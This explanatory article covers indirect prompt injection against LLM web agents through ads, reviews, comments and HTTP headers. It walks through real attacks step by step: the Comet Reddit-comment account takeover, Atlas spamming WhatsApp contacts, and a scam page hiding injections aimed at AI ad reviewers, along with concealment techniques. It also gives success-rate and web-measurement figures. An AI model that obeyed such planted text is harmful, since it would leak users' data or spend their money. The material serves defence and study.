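# Prompt Injection Through Third-Party Content: Advertisements, Retrieved Web Pages and Automated Buying

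## What is third-party prompt injection?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An attacker places text in material that the model should treat as data, such as a web page it has to summarise, and the model follows that text as an instruction. In third-party prompt injection, the text comes from someone other than the user, the company that runs the product (the application operator) or the owner of the website where it appears. Third parties include advertisers, product reviewers, commenters and marketplace sellers. The operator has often chosen the channel that delivers their text and has some reason to trust it, because an ad network signs a contract and a newspaper has a reputation to protect. But the network and the newspaper did not write the advertisement and may never have read it.

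The developer Simon Willison (2025) recalls in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection* on the advertising trade site PPC Land, dates the name to 12 September 2022 and the discovery to May of that year, when the company Preamble privately reported the flaw to OpenAI as "command injection". Willison complains that many people now use the term for any trick that gets a model to say something embarrassing, which he calls jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get past the model's safety training, whereas prompt injection requires trusted and untrusted text to be mixed in one prompt.

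### How a prompt comes together

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. An application that holds a conversation, looks things up and acts on the results works by repeatedly having the model continue one long text. Hugging Face's programming guide *Chat templates* describes how the program keeps a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant, and joins them into a single sequence, usually with special markers to show where each message starts and whose it is.

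OpenAI publishes a worked example for gpt-oss, its family of openly downloadable models. The prompt opens with a system message that gives the model's identity and the current date. A developer message follows, with the operator's instructions (here, to use a friendly tone) and a list of functions the model may call, including one that looks up the weather. The user then asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model can only write text, so it writes a request for the weather function and stops. The application runs the function, adds the result (sunny, 20 degrees) to the prompt as a tool message, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The model then answers the user.

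If the function fetched a web page instead of a weather report, the page's text, including advertisements and reader comments, would appear in the same place. Some applications add text to the prompt without a function call from the model. They search a store of documents for passages related to the user's question and paste in the best matches, a method called retrieval.

OpenAI also ranks the roles by authority, with system first, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool output. Developers train models to follow a ranking like this, called the instruction hierarchy, but the markers that separate the roles are tokens in the sequence, and the model's response to them is learned in training. As an example of how weak this convention is, Hugging Face notes that if a programmer omits the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying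 to it.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much role markers matter when a text's wording suggests a different role. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers of five roles and trained a classifier to tell the roles apart from the model's internal activity, so the markers were the only difference it could learn. In a short conversation about gardening, the classifier gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning when the markers were correct, 83% when the researchers removed every marker, and 85% when they relabelled the entire conversation as user text. They found the same pattern, across several models, in text that was phrased like a user's request but labelled as tool output. An instruction on a fetched web page is in the same position, because the attacker fully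 controls its phrasing but cannot change its label.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the attacker types into the application, usually to extract its hidden instructions or get round a content rule. In indirect injection, the attacker instead plants the instruction in content that the model will read on someone else's behalf. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, so the recruiter gets a corrupted score despite typing nothing unusual.

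In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described indirect prompt injection and gave the first systematic account of what an attacker could do with it, from data theft to false summaries. They built mock applications on GPT-4 that could search, read email and keep notes. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, through a browser sidebar that let it read whatever page the user had open. They hid instructions in that page's HTML comments, which browsers don't display. Bing Chat followed them, usually for the rest of the conversation, and its filter let through text on the page that it would normally block if a user typed it. In one demonstration, the planted text got Bing Chat to promote something in its answer without disclosing that it was an advertisement.

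Greshake and colleagues left measuring how often such attacks would work to later research, because success is hard to count in an open-ended conversation, though they remarked that many of their prompts worked on the first attempt. They kept their injections on local files and mock services to avoid harming anyone, so they had no results from pages that a search engine had found on the open web.

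An attacker can inject instructions through a page that someone else owns. Chrome for Developers (2026) warns programmers that user comments on an otherwise trustworthy site can contain malicious instructions for an agent. A group at UC Berkeley uses the term "cross-site prompting" for this kind of injection, in which a third party steers a visitor's agent through a harmless site.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

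SQL is the language many programs use to send commands to databases. A carelessly written website inserts the text a visitor types into a form directly into a database command and runs the result. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the data early and add a command of their own. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, in which the program first sends the database a command with blanks in it. The database works out the command's structure before the visitor's text fills the blanks, so it only stores or compares that text, whatever it contains.

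A language model has no equivalent of the blanks. As David C explains, the model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and no part of that process separates instructions from data. A complete separation is also hard to picture, because a model has to interpret text as language, including any requests in it, to summarise a page or compare two product listings.

David C prefers to compare prompt injection to the "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". This is a judgement about current models, and he words it as a strong possibility. He advises developers to reduce the likelihood and damage of an injection, and to keep models out of systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Even with a real remedy available, SQL injection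 attacks peaked only around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, because few websites had applied it.

### How a web agent perceives a page

A web agent is a model that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates to carry out a user's task. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which browser agents observe the page, decide on an action, carry it out and observe the result. *Build agent-friendly websites*, written by Kulikowski and More for site owners, lists the three main forms this observation takes.

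Raw HTML is the complete code of the page. It is very long and includes text that human visitors don't see, such as code comments and elements hidden by the page's styling. The accessibility tree is a condensed outline that browsers build for screen readers, with an entry for each heading, link, button and field. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives the example of a single form field, for a weight in kilograms, that took up more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of the tree. However, many sites label their elements poorly, so the outline can have gaps. A screenshot avoids that problem because the agent sees the page much as a person would, but Search Engine Journal notes that screenshots are slow to process and use many tokens. SitePoint describes Anthropic's Computer Use as relying mainly on screenshots and OpenAI's Atlas browser as relying on accessibility labels, and says most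 commercial agents combine the methods.

An attacker can place instructions in whichever form of a page an agent reads. An agent that reads HTML can receive them through hidden text, and one that reads the accessibility tree can receive them through image descriptions or button labels. According to Rijo, the browser company Brave showed that instructions could reach an agent through the pixels of a screenshot alone.

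When the agent works from text, the software around the model numbers each element, and the model replies with a command such as "click element 1582". When the agent works from a screenshot, the model gives coordinates instead. A browser keeps track of which server each frame of a page came from, and stops code in an advertisement's frame from reading or changing the page around it. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, points out that the agent's version of the page generally drops these boundaries. An advertisement and the shop's own checkout button can then both reach the model as text, perhaps a few lines apart.

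### The path of one advertisement

Iqbal cites a measurement showing that third parties are present on 92% of web pages, and advertising is one of the main reasons. Software buys much of this advertising while the page is loading, often in an auction for that single page view. This is called programmatic buying. The companies between the advertiser and the website are called ad intermediaries.

Suppose a shoe company wants to advertise on a newspaper's website. The company or its agency makes the creative, the trade's term for an advertisement's image, text or code as delivered, and uploads it to a buying platform with a budget and a description of the target audience. At this point the advertiser and the agency have seen the creative, and the platform can check it, typically with automated scans and some human review. But the upload may be only a short piece of code that fetches the real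 creative from another server later. In that case, the platform has checked only what the server sent on the day of the review.

A reader then opens an article. The newspaper's page notifies its selling platform of an empty ad space, and the selling platform offers the space through an exchange, which requests bids from many buying platforms. (One company often runs both the selling platform and the exchange.) The offer describes the space, the page and to some extent the reader, but it contains no creative. Within a fraction of a second, the shoe company's buying platform returns a price and either the creative's code or an address for that code. The exchange picks a winner. The exchange and the selling platform can both inspect the creative at this point, but the auction is too fast for a person to review it, so they rely on scans of samples or on an earlier check of the same creative.

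The selling platform passes the winning code to the page, and the reader's browser runs it and fetches the images and text it calls for. The newspaper set its rules beforehand, for instance by blocking gambling advertisements or a particular company. Its staff usually see the creative only if they load the page themselves and happen to get the same one. The reader's browser may therefore be the first place where the complete creative exists, and a web agent working there reads it.

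### Three conditions that are dangerous together

The possible effects of an injected instruction depend on what the model can access. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent can read private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can send information out. For example, an assistant that can read its user's email might summarise a web page containing an instruction to find a password-reset email and send its contents to the attacker. The assistant can do this just by loading an image from the attacker's server, because the image's address can include the stolen text. A link can also include the text, which is sent when the user clicks it.

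This theft fails if any one of the three is missing. An agent that browses inside a user's logged-in accounts tends to have all three, because the accounts hold private data, the pages hold third-party content, and just visiting an address sends information to whoever runs the server.

The trifecta is a rule about data theft, but advertisers and sellers may want something other than data. An agent with a payment method can buy the wrong product without leaking any private data. Rijo describes a finding from StakeBench, a test of shopping agents published in June 2026, in which the shopper still received an acceptable recommendation but a competing seller lost out. An operator who had blocked every route for data theft would still be exposed to this.

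### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report the strength of an injection as an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model did what the attacker wanted. The definition of success can differ between studies, so a reader has to check it before comparing rates.

Ye and colleagues use two definitions of a successful attack. In their agent experiment, an attack succeeds when the agent uploads a file of secrets to an outside server. In their chatbot experiment, it succeeds when the model complies with a harmful request from a standard set of 313. Iqbal counts the attacks that get past the part of the agent that plans its steps. With a conventional planner, 73.1% did so in a test on 1,091 real web pages with planted attacks, though the agent may not complete every step it plans. Rijo cites a Meta benchmark in which injections succeeded "partially" in up to 86% of cases. He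 also cites a StakeBench trial in which researchers altered only a product's image. Agents then chose that product 76.67% of the time, up from 10%. Because agents sometimes chose it without an attack, the attack's effect is the difference between the two figures.

The choice of attack can change the result as much as the definition can. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain command in a web page that an agent had to summarise, it worked in 26% of trials on gpt-oss-20b and 0 to 2% on every other model. Adding text that imitated the model's own reasoning raised the rate to between 56 and 70% on all of them. Most of the models would have seemed safe if only the first attack had been tested. Scale also matters, particularly in advertising, where one ad may appear on many pages. An attack that works 1% of the time would succeed about 1,000 times in 100,000 page views by agents.

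## Why can content from a trusted source carry an attacker's instructions?

Trust in a website usually rests on its identity or on a contract. Both concern a company, and companies pass on a lot of text they did not write. When a browser opens a secure connection, it checks a certificate, a digital document showing that the server belongs to the address in the address bar. This protects readers against impostors but does not establish who wrote the text on the page. An ad network may promise a newspaper by contract that its advertisers will follow certain rules. If an advertiser breaks them, the newspaper can complain or stop paying, but readers will already have seen the advertisement.

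### Four authors on one shop page

In *Prismata*, a defence for web agents, Villa and Tan (2026) sort the contents of a page selling a bow tie on a large online marketplace into four classes by author. The site's developers wrote the menus, the "add to cart" button and the link to the user's account. A seller wrote the product's title and description. Customers wrote the reviews and chose the names beside them. An advertiser supplied the banner at the side.

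The shop knows some of these people much better than others. It employs the developers, and the seller has at least signed up and accepted its terms. A reviewer may have given it only an email address. The shop may never have heard of the advertiser, because an ad network filled the ad space. Human visitors can usually tell the four apart from the layout, since reviews sit under a heading with stars beside them and banners carry a "sponsored" label.

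In Villa and Tan's example, a user named Alice asks her agent to order the best-reviewed bow tie. In one review, an attacker tells agents to reply to it with the user's credit card details. Alice's agent has to read the reviews to do its job, so it reads this one, along with the seller's description, the banner and the shop's own buttons. The whole page reaches the model as a single tool result with a single label, so the role markers described earlier don't help.

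Any of the three outside authors could be the attacker. *DoomArena* (2025), a framework for testing agents, includes an attacker who buys banner space and puts instructions in the image's text description, which most people never see. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues point out in *Mind the Web* (2025) that an advertiser can also choose its audience, such as the customers of one bank. A reviewer has to wait for a suitable agent to read the review.

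A record of each piece of content's provenance, meaning who wrote it and how it arrived, would help an agent tell these authors apart. Browsers keep only a rough record. They attribute an element to a third party if it sits in that party's frame or loads a file from its server, but they attribute anything a third-party script writes directly into the page to the site itself. In September 2026, Iqbal crawled the landing pages of 1,270 websites and recorded which company's script had created or changed each element. By this record, third parties supplied 22.7% of the elements on an average page, compared with 10% by the browser's method. The browser missed 58.7% of all third-party elements, including about nine in ten of those that accept text or submit forms.

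The true gap may be somewhat smaller. Iqbal identifies companies by domain name, so a shop that serves its own scripts from a second domain could count as two parties. Some elements also qualified only because a third party had changed their behavior, not their text. But an agent that trusts everything under the shop's name would still trust a lot of text from other companies.

### What a browser can contain

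Browsers have restricted third-party code for decades, mainly through the same-origin policy. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an origin as the combination of a page's protocol (such as http or https), host name and port number. A script on a page from one origin cannot read data from a page with a different origin, so a games site can't read the email that the user has open in the next tab.

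Websites add restrictions of their own. They can place an advertisement in a sandboxed frame, a small page within the page. The browser then keeps the advertisement's code away from the rest of the page and can block downloads and pop-ups. Sites can also send a content security policy with the page, a set of rules that limits which servers may supply scripts. They sanitise customers' comments by removing anything that a browser would run as code.

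All of these measures limit what code can do, and they leave text alone because text can't do anything in a browser. A sentence in a review can't open Alice's account settings, however it is worded. Most outside content is inert. Villa and Tan had language models label 5,664 saved pages. The models found 90,408 pieces of content from users, sellers and outside companies, and only 1.2% of these contained anything an agent could click or fill in.

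It can include a request to open them, though, and a web agent that reads the request can carry it out. The agent often works in the user's session, with the cookies and other browser data that prove to each website that the user has logged in. Browsers let a person copy a card number from one tab and paste it into another because people are entitled to move their own data. When an agent does the same, the websites receive the same clicks and keystrokes. Other safeguards also rely on a person being present. Iqbal mentions that browsers wait for a click before opening certain pop-ups, require permission before a site uses the camera, and display the site's address for the user to check.

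*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read an update about a billing project and summarise the next steps. An attacker has left a note on the page claiming that an access review is holding up the project and suggesting that the reader accept the default option. The note links to a consent screen on a different site, where the agent would grant access that the user never mentioned. The same-origin policy doesn't prevent this because no script crosses from one site to the other.

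Wang and colleagues measured how often an agent carries data across such a boundary. They built imitation web pages of ten kinds that hold private data, such as banking and email, and five kinds on which an attacker could place text, such as Reddit and Google Forms. The agent did an ordinary task on a private page, then another on a page with planted instructions. A run counted as a leak only if the agent wrote the exact data the attacker wanted into the second page. OpenAI's Atlas browser leaked data in 99 of 150 runs across all pairings. It leaked in 29 of 30 runs on Google Forms, where an attacker can own the whole page, and in 12 of 30 on GitHub, where an attacker might control only a comment. Each pairing was run only three times, so the figures for individual pairings are rough. The researchers saw no leaks in this set-up when they removed the planted text, so the text was the cause.

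They did find leaks without an attacker when one site's page contained a frame from another. They asked BrowserOS, an open-source browser, to summarise everything on the page and write the summary into a text box on the outer page. It copied the framed site's data into the outer page every time. The request sounded harmless, and the agent had no way to detect that it would move data between origins.

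In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined seven products and found that they differed widely in how much access they gave their agents. According to the University of Washington, an attacker could find ways around the same-origin policy in four of them. The researchers carried out an attack on Atlas and found the conditions for similar attacks in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. Browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer.

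### Cross-site prompting

The attack on Alice is an example of cross-site prompting, a term that Villa and Tan modelled on cross-site scripting. In that older attack, an attacker plants code on a harmless website, perhaps in a comment, and the code runs in other visitors' browsers. It runs with the site's authority, so it can read or change whatever the visitor could on that site.

The comparison fits the attacker's position well. In both attacks, the site is honest and the attacker only needs to be able to post on it. Both also use the site's own features against the visitor. An injected review can get the agent to send a direct message, post a reply or change an account setting, all without the attacker owning a server.

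The comparison with cross-site scripting is less useful for finding a remedy. A website can defend against cross-site scripting by removing code from comments, because the rules of HTML determine what counts as code. As the comparison with SQL injection showed, no such rules determine which text in a model's prompt counts as an instruction, and a filter that removed every sentence that might be one would remove most reviews. A website can also confine an advertisement's code to a frame, but there is no equivalent way to confine the advertisement's words once they are in the model's prompt.

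The two attacks also differ in reach. A script planted on a shop's page has only the shop's authority, so the same-origin policy keeps it out of the visitor's email. An agent may be able to use every site where the user has logged in. SecurityWeek therefore prefers to compare attacks on agents to cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes the browser send a request to another site, such as an order to transfer money, and the user's login makes the request look genuine. This comparison still understates what an agent can do, because the same-origin policy normally stops the malicious page from reading the reply, whereas an agent can read it and decide what to do next.

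The new attack is less reliable than planted code, which does the same thing in every browser that runs it, because a model may ignore planted text. Villa and Tan tested an undefended agent running on GPT-5.4-mini. Pop-ups with misleading messages got it to click in 64 to 100% of trials, depending on the message. They also tried an attack closer to their own definition, in which planted text told the agent to change the email address on the user's account. This succeeded once in 21 attempts in one version of the test and never in 21 attempts in another. Getting an agent to click is evidently much easier than getting it to complete the several steps of a crime that benefits the attacker, at least with these attacks.

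Villa and Tan exclude false reviews that merely persuade an agent to prefer one product. They regard these as a problem for the shop's moderators that existed long before agents. Their distinction depends on whether the attacker needs the agent to do something outside its task. If the task is to choose a bow tie, a review that lies about bow ties targets the agent's judgement and requires no extra power.

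### A stranger's comment in Perplexity's Comet

The best-known demonstration of an attack across sites involved Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI agent. In July 2025, researchers at the browser company Brave found that when a user asked Comet to summarise a page, it passed part of the page to the model without separating that text from the user's request. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe how they exploited this flaw. Brave was building a competing agent at the time, which gave it a reason to publicise the flaw, but Perplexity acknowledged the problem.

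The user in the demonstration opened a Reddit post and clicked Comet's button to summarize it. A comment under the post contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text from people until they click it. Following these instructions, the agent opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address there. It then opened Perplexity's login page at an address with an extra dot at the end. Browsers treat this as a separate site, so the user's existing login did not apply, and Perplexity emailed a one-time code. The agent read the code in Gmail, where the user was already logged in. It then posted the code and the email address on Reddit as a reply to the comment, where the attacker could use them to take over the account.

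The user did nothing after the first click. Reddit, Perplexity's login page and Gmail were all genuine, and each handled an ordinary request from a logged-in browser. Checking each site's identity would not have revealed the attack, because it came from a sentence that a stranger had posted on Reddit.

Brave reported the flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser on 25 July. Perplexity made a first repair two days later, which Brave found incomplete the next day. On 13 August the flaw appeared to be gone. Brave published the details a week later, but afterwards added that further tests had shown Comet was still not fully protected. PPC Land's *comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying that the company had fixed the vulnerability. According to *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025), Brave reported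 on 1 October that instructions could also enter Comet through screenshots.

Perplexity had paid for a test of this type of attack before Comet came out. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how the security firm found four techniques in April 2025 and used them to take a user's emails from Gmail when the user asked for a summary of an attacker's page. Perplexity's security lead says that the work helped to close these gaps before launch. Brave's discovery in July suggests that the company had closed particular routes but not fixed the general weakness. Such a weakness can be hard to detect. One attack in the audit contained three accidental spelling mistakes, and when the testers corrected them, the agent recognised the message as a fraud and ignored it, so a test of only the corrected version would have made the agent seem safe.

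Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes how a calendar invitation got Comet to read files on the user's computer and send their contents to an outside website. Zenity reported this in October 2025, and Perplexity responded with a different kind of repair, a rule in the browser's code that blocks the agent from opening local files. Zenity confirmed on 13 February 2026 that the rule worked. The rule doesn't depend on the model recognising a malicious invitation, so rewording the invitation won't get round it. But it protects only local files. In tests that Wang and colleagues published in June 2026, Comet running on Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked private data to a Google Forms page in all 30 runs.

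Other companies' agents have had similar trouble. In August 2026, Zenity presented more than 20 security problems in browser agents from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity (Gulf News, *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam to all your WhatsApp*). A comment on X led OpenAI's Atlas browser to a page with hidden instructions, which Atlas followed by messaging all of the user's WhatsApp contacts. Zenity had told OpenAI in January, and OpenAI said it had since strengthened the protections. OpenAI had also scheduled Atlas to close on 9 August, though it was moving the browsing features into other products.

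### Why vetting advertisements fails

Advertisements, unlike Reddit comments, are supposed to be checked before they appear. But criminals have been getting malicious advertisements past those checks since long before web agents existed, to spread viruses or send readers to scams.

In September 2009, someone posing as Vonage, an internet telephone company that had advertised on The New York Times's website before, bought advertising space there. The impostor ran normal Vonage advertisements for about a week, then over a weekend replaced the approved advertisements with false virus warnings meant to sell fake security software. The newspaper thought it was dealing with a known customer, so it had let the advertiser deliver the advertisements from an outside company's server that it had not vetted.

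An advertiser can also change the page an advertisement links to without changing the advertisement that the reviewer approved. An agent that follows the link may then read injected instructions on the landing page. Advertisers can also use cloaking, which means showing different content to different visitors. The advertiser's server tries to recognise reviewers, for example by network address, and shows them something innocent. It might also recognise agents and show the injected text only to them.

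Resale makes it harder for a site owner to know which companies to vet. A network that has no advertisement for a space may offer it to another network, which may pass it on again. The newspaper has a contract only with the first network, and the company that fills the space may know nothing about the newspaper. Iqbal cites measurements, which cover more than advertising, showing that the median site among the thousand most popular includes 66 third parties, and that about half of all websites display content from companies that their third parties brought in.

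The companies in the chain also have limited reason to check advertisements closely. Most of them earn money only when an advertisement runs, and careful review takes time. The person harmed is the reader, who may not connect a virus with a banner from last week. Big networks do check, because scandals lose them customers and damage their reputations, but each company would still gain from leaving careful review to the next one. Users are even less likely to complain about an injected instruction, because someone using a web agent may never look at the page.

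Automated review has a further weakness when the reviewer is a language model, because an injection can target the reviewer itself. Playtech's *Browserul care face totul în locul tău poate vedea totul despre tine* reports that researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found such an injection on a page with deceptive advertising for "military glasses". Hidden text written for an automated moderation system stated that the advertisement had already passed review and needed approval.

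Malicious advertisements have mostly used code and fraudulent links, which scanning companies know how to look for. An injected sentence may contain neither. For example, it might suggest that the agent compare prices on another page, and a reviewer looking for viruses would have no reason to block it.

### What each party expects of the others

A trust boundary is a point where content passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one, and security engineers expect someone to check the content there. An advertisement crosses several on its way to a model, and the companies on either side of each can easily assume the other will check it.

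The operator of a shopping assistant may assume that a reputable ad network has screened the advertisements and that the model's developer has trained the model to ignore stray commands. But the network screens advertisements with human viewers in mind. It looks for malware, fraud and banned products, and can count on the browser's sandbox to contain any code that gets through. It may not know that a model will read the advertisement. The developer supplies a general tool and can't see where each operator gets its text, so it has to leave the choice of sources and permissions to the operator. Each company's expectations are reasonable, but together they mean that nobody checks whether the advertisement's wording could act as an instruction.

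Some of these expectations contradict what the other party has said publicly. Iqbal quotes OpenAI's admission that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", so an operator who relies on training alone expects protection that the developer does not promise. Responsibility is just as unsettled among browser makers. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) described attacks on several agentic browsers but left out the products' names because the companies had declined to coordinate the disclosure.

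A check can also be wrong about who wrote something. Iqbal reports that Chrome's agent hides frames from origins unrelated to the user's task. This works for an advertisement in its own frame, but if an advertiser's script writes the same words directly into the shop's page, they have the shop's origin and the agent treats them as the shop's own.

In another of Zenity's experiments, reported by Gulf News, Atlas added a delivery address and put a tablet in the cart on a signed-in Amazon account before OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from completing the purchase. The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to buy the tablet. Rufus was given no injected text, but it placed the order because the request came from the customer's logged-in account.

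## What has been found on live web pages, and do models obey it?

Researchers staged most of the attacks described so far on pages they had prepared themselves. The danger on the live web depends on how many pages contain text written to direct a model, what that text is meant to achieve, and whether models obey it. Anyone with a copy of the web can count the injected text and look for clues to its purpose, but finding out whether a model obeyed requires testing the model or seeing its operator's records.

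### How common injected text is

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched for injected text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They processed about half of the archive's October 2025 edition, which gave them 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts. (A host is roughly one website.)

They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, including many ways of telling a model to disregard earlier instructions, and searched every page for them. This produces many false alarms, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Two reviewers therefore sorted the matches in groups of similar pages and kept only text that served as an instruction to a model. Of 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, they confirmed 12,075. They counted every match in an HTTP header as an injection, since such phrases have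 no ordinary use there. HTTP headers are technical fields that a server sends with a page and that browsers don't display.

Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. They found 3,312 of the injections by searching for the suspicious phrases on Censys and Shodan, which are search engines for internet-connected servers. In Common Crawl alone, injections were on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000, and those pages belonged to 285 hosts, about one in 87,000. Dividing 1.2 billion URLs by all 15,387 injections gives one for every 78,000 URLs, which overstates how common they are because it includes the results of the targeted searches.

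Third-party content accounts for only a small share of these injections. Site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections in Common Crawl, and more than half of those were in headers, which an advertiser or reviewer normally can't change. Another 2,124 were in material that outsiders had placed on a platform, such as job postings, and 220 were in comments and other user posts. Together, these outside contributions affected 2,185 pages, or about one in 550,000.

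The count leaves out most advertisements. Common Crawl saves what a site's server returns and doesn't run the page's scripts, so it misses any advertisement that a browser would fetch after an auction. Researchers have planted instructions in advertisements in experiments such as AdInject, but this archive can't show how often real advertisers do so. The archive also lacks pages behind a login, including much of social media, and any injections that sites hide from its crawler by cloaking. The phrase list would miss instructions in images, in most languages other than English or in unusual wording. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their figure as a lower bound.

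Much of the injected text is copied. It falls into 363 templates, 54 of which cover 95% of the cases. The most common template, an instruction to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. Another appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. A site operator can add the same header to every page with one change to the server's settings, so the number of pages is a poor measure of how many people are injecting prompts.

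To find out how long injections last, the researchers looked up older copies of the same pages in the Internet Archive. Of the copies from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection. This method favours long-lived text because it excludes pages where someone had already removed the injection. But when the researchers revisited pages with injections in ordinary HTML elements in January 2026, about a third of those injections had gone, for example because a listing had closed.

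Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites and most concentrated on sites ranked between 100,000 and one million. Job boards and shopping sites, which publish a lot of text by outsiders, were among the exceptions, with elevated rates even in some of the higher ranks.

A later scan suggests that text addressed to AI agents is much more common than attempts to hijack them. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) reports a scan of 217 million Common Crawl responses by the security company Signals Corps. The company found 7,959 sites that sent headers aimed at AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts. It also read the llms.txt files of 113,457 sites, where site owners can address language models directly, and found two injection attempts.

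Some of these attempts are jokes or research. IlSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI* describes a header meant to make models answer "meow". Another header belonged to AgentPwn, a decoy site that researchers run to study agents. It instructed agents to run a command, supposedly to fix security problems. The command would download and start a legitimate security scanner.

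### What the authors want

Khodayari and colleagues also classified all 15,387 injections by aim. The counts below overlap because one injection could have several aims.

| Aim | Injections | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model's work | 8,894 | Return random numbers or endless text |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | Do not train on this page or reuse it |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | Include a telltale phrase in the answer |
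| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do something unrelated |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | Recommend it, cite it or rate it highly |
| Steal data | 13 | Reveal hidden instructions or secret keys |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption, promotion and theft as offensive, and protection and bot detection as defensive. The two are hard to tell apart from wording alone. A site owner who tells crawlers to return random numbers may only want to spoil the data of companies that copy the site without permission. One notice in the collection contains both kinds of demand, an order to produce random output and a claim that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. The researchers see the conflict between content owners and data collectors as the main setting for injections, so many of the "offensive" cases may be protests against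 scraping.

An injection that defends a website can still work against an agent's user. Some job advertisements tell AI systems to begin an application with a particular phrase so the employer can identify automated applications. An agent that obeys is following a third party's instruction against the interests of the applicant it works for.

Advertisers and sellers most resemble the people who write injections to promote something. Of these injections, 1,040 promoted content or products, 502 demanded positive reviews and 48 promoted job candidates. Their writers want a more favourable answer and don't need the agent to enter an account or send data anywhere.

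Google found a similar mix when it searched Common Crawl, and published its findings on 23 April 2026, according to Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse*. Its researchers searched for common injection phrases, had Google's Gemini model judge the intent of each match and whether it seemed out of place on the page, then checked the results by hand. Some injections were pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone. Other site owners wanted summaries of their pages to include useful context. Businesses asked assistants to recommend them over competitors, in one case with an elaborate prompt that an automated marketing tool had apparently written. One site tried to deter agents by luring them to a page that never finishes loading.

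Google saw few attempts to steal data, and the example it published was a site owner's experiment. It also found commands to delete the files on a user's computer, but thought the one it gave as an example was unlikely to succeed. Security researchers had published more advanced methods of data theft in 2025, but Google saw no significant use of them on the web.

Google nevertheless reported a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could represent a handful of pages or thousands. Google also did not explain whether it had adjusted for the size of Common Crawl's monthly editions, which range from two to three billion pages. Three months is a short period to support its forecast that attacks will soon grow in scale and sophistication. Google describes only theft and destruction as malicious, so the figure doesn't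 show whether marketing injections also became more common.

### Unit 42's severity scale

Security companies have described individual pages in more detail. In March 2026, Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* presented 12 cases, with a scale that rates each injection by what its author intended:

- **Low:** waste the model's time or spoil its output, for example with nonsense.
- **Medium:** bias a judgement, such as the assessment of a job candidate or a business.
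- **High:** make money or deliver a scam, for instance through a forced purchase or the promotion of a phishing site.
- **Critical:** destroy data, leak secrets or crash a system.

Unit 42 rated intent rather than likelihood of success because it had little information about which techniques work. One case rated critical is an instruction for agents to delete their database, in a single line of a page's code. It would have no effect on an agent without database access.

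Several of the other cases involve money. A running blog instructed agents to buy a pair of shoes. A library of 3D models asked them to donate through a payment link, and two more sites instructed them to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. The site of a spa in Costa Rica asked for only favourable reviews. Of all the aims Unit 42 detected, 28.6% were to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past content moderation. Unit 42 published no total, so readers cannot convert these percentages into numbers of pages.

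### The scam page for an automated ad reviewer

The "military glasses" page mentioned earlier, with its hidden claim that the advertisement had already passed review, is the case closest to advertising. Unit 42 first reported the page in December 2025 and believes this was the first report of a live injection against an AI ad reviewer. Human visitors see a false discount, invented customer comments and a button that leads to a checkout page.

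The page's code contains 24 injection attempts, some of which the author had labelled as numbered layers. They carry much the same message in different forms, so a filter could catch most of them and still let one through to the model. The methods fall into four broad families:

- **Visual concealment:** The text is on the page, but too small, too transparent or too far off-screen for a person to see.
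- **Hiding in the code:** The author puts the text in parts of the page's code that browsers don't normally display, such as the attributes of an element.
- **Late assembly:** A script puts the instruction together after the page has loaded, sometimes after a delay, so a scanner that reads only the original code finds nothing.
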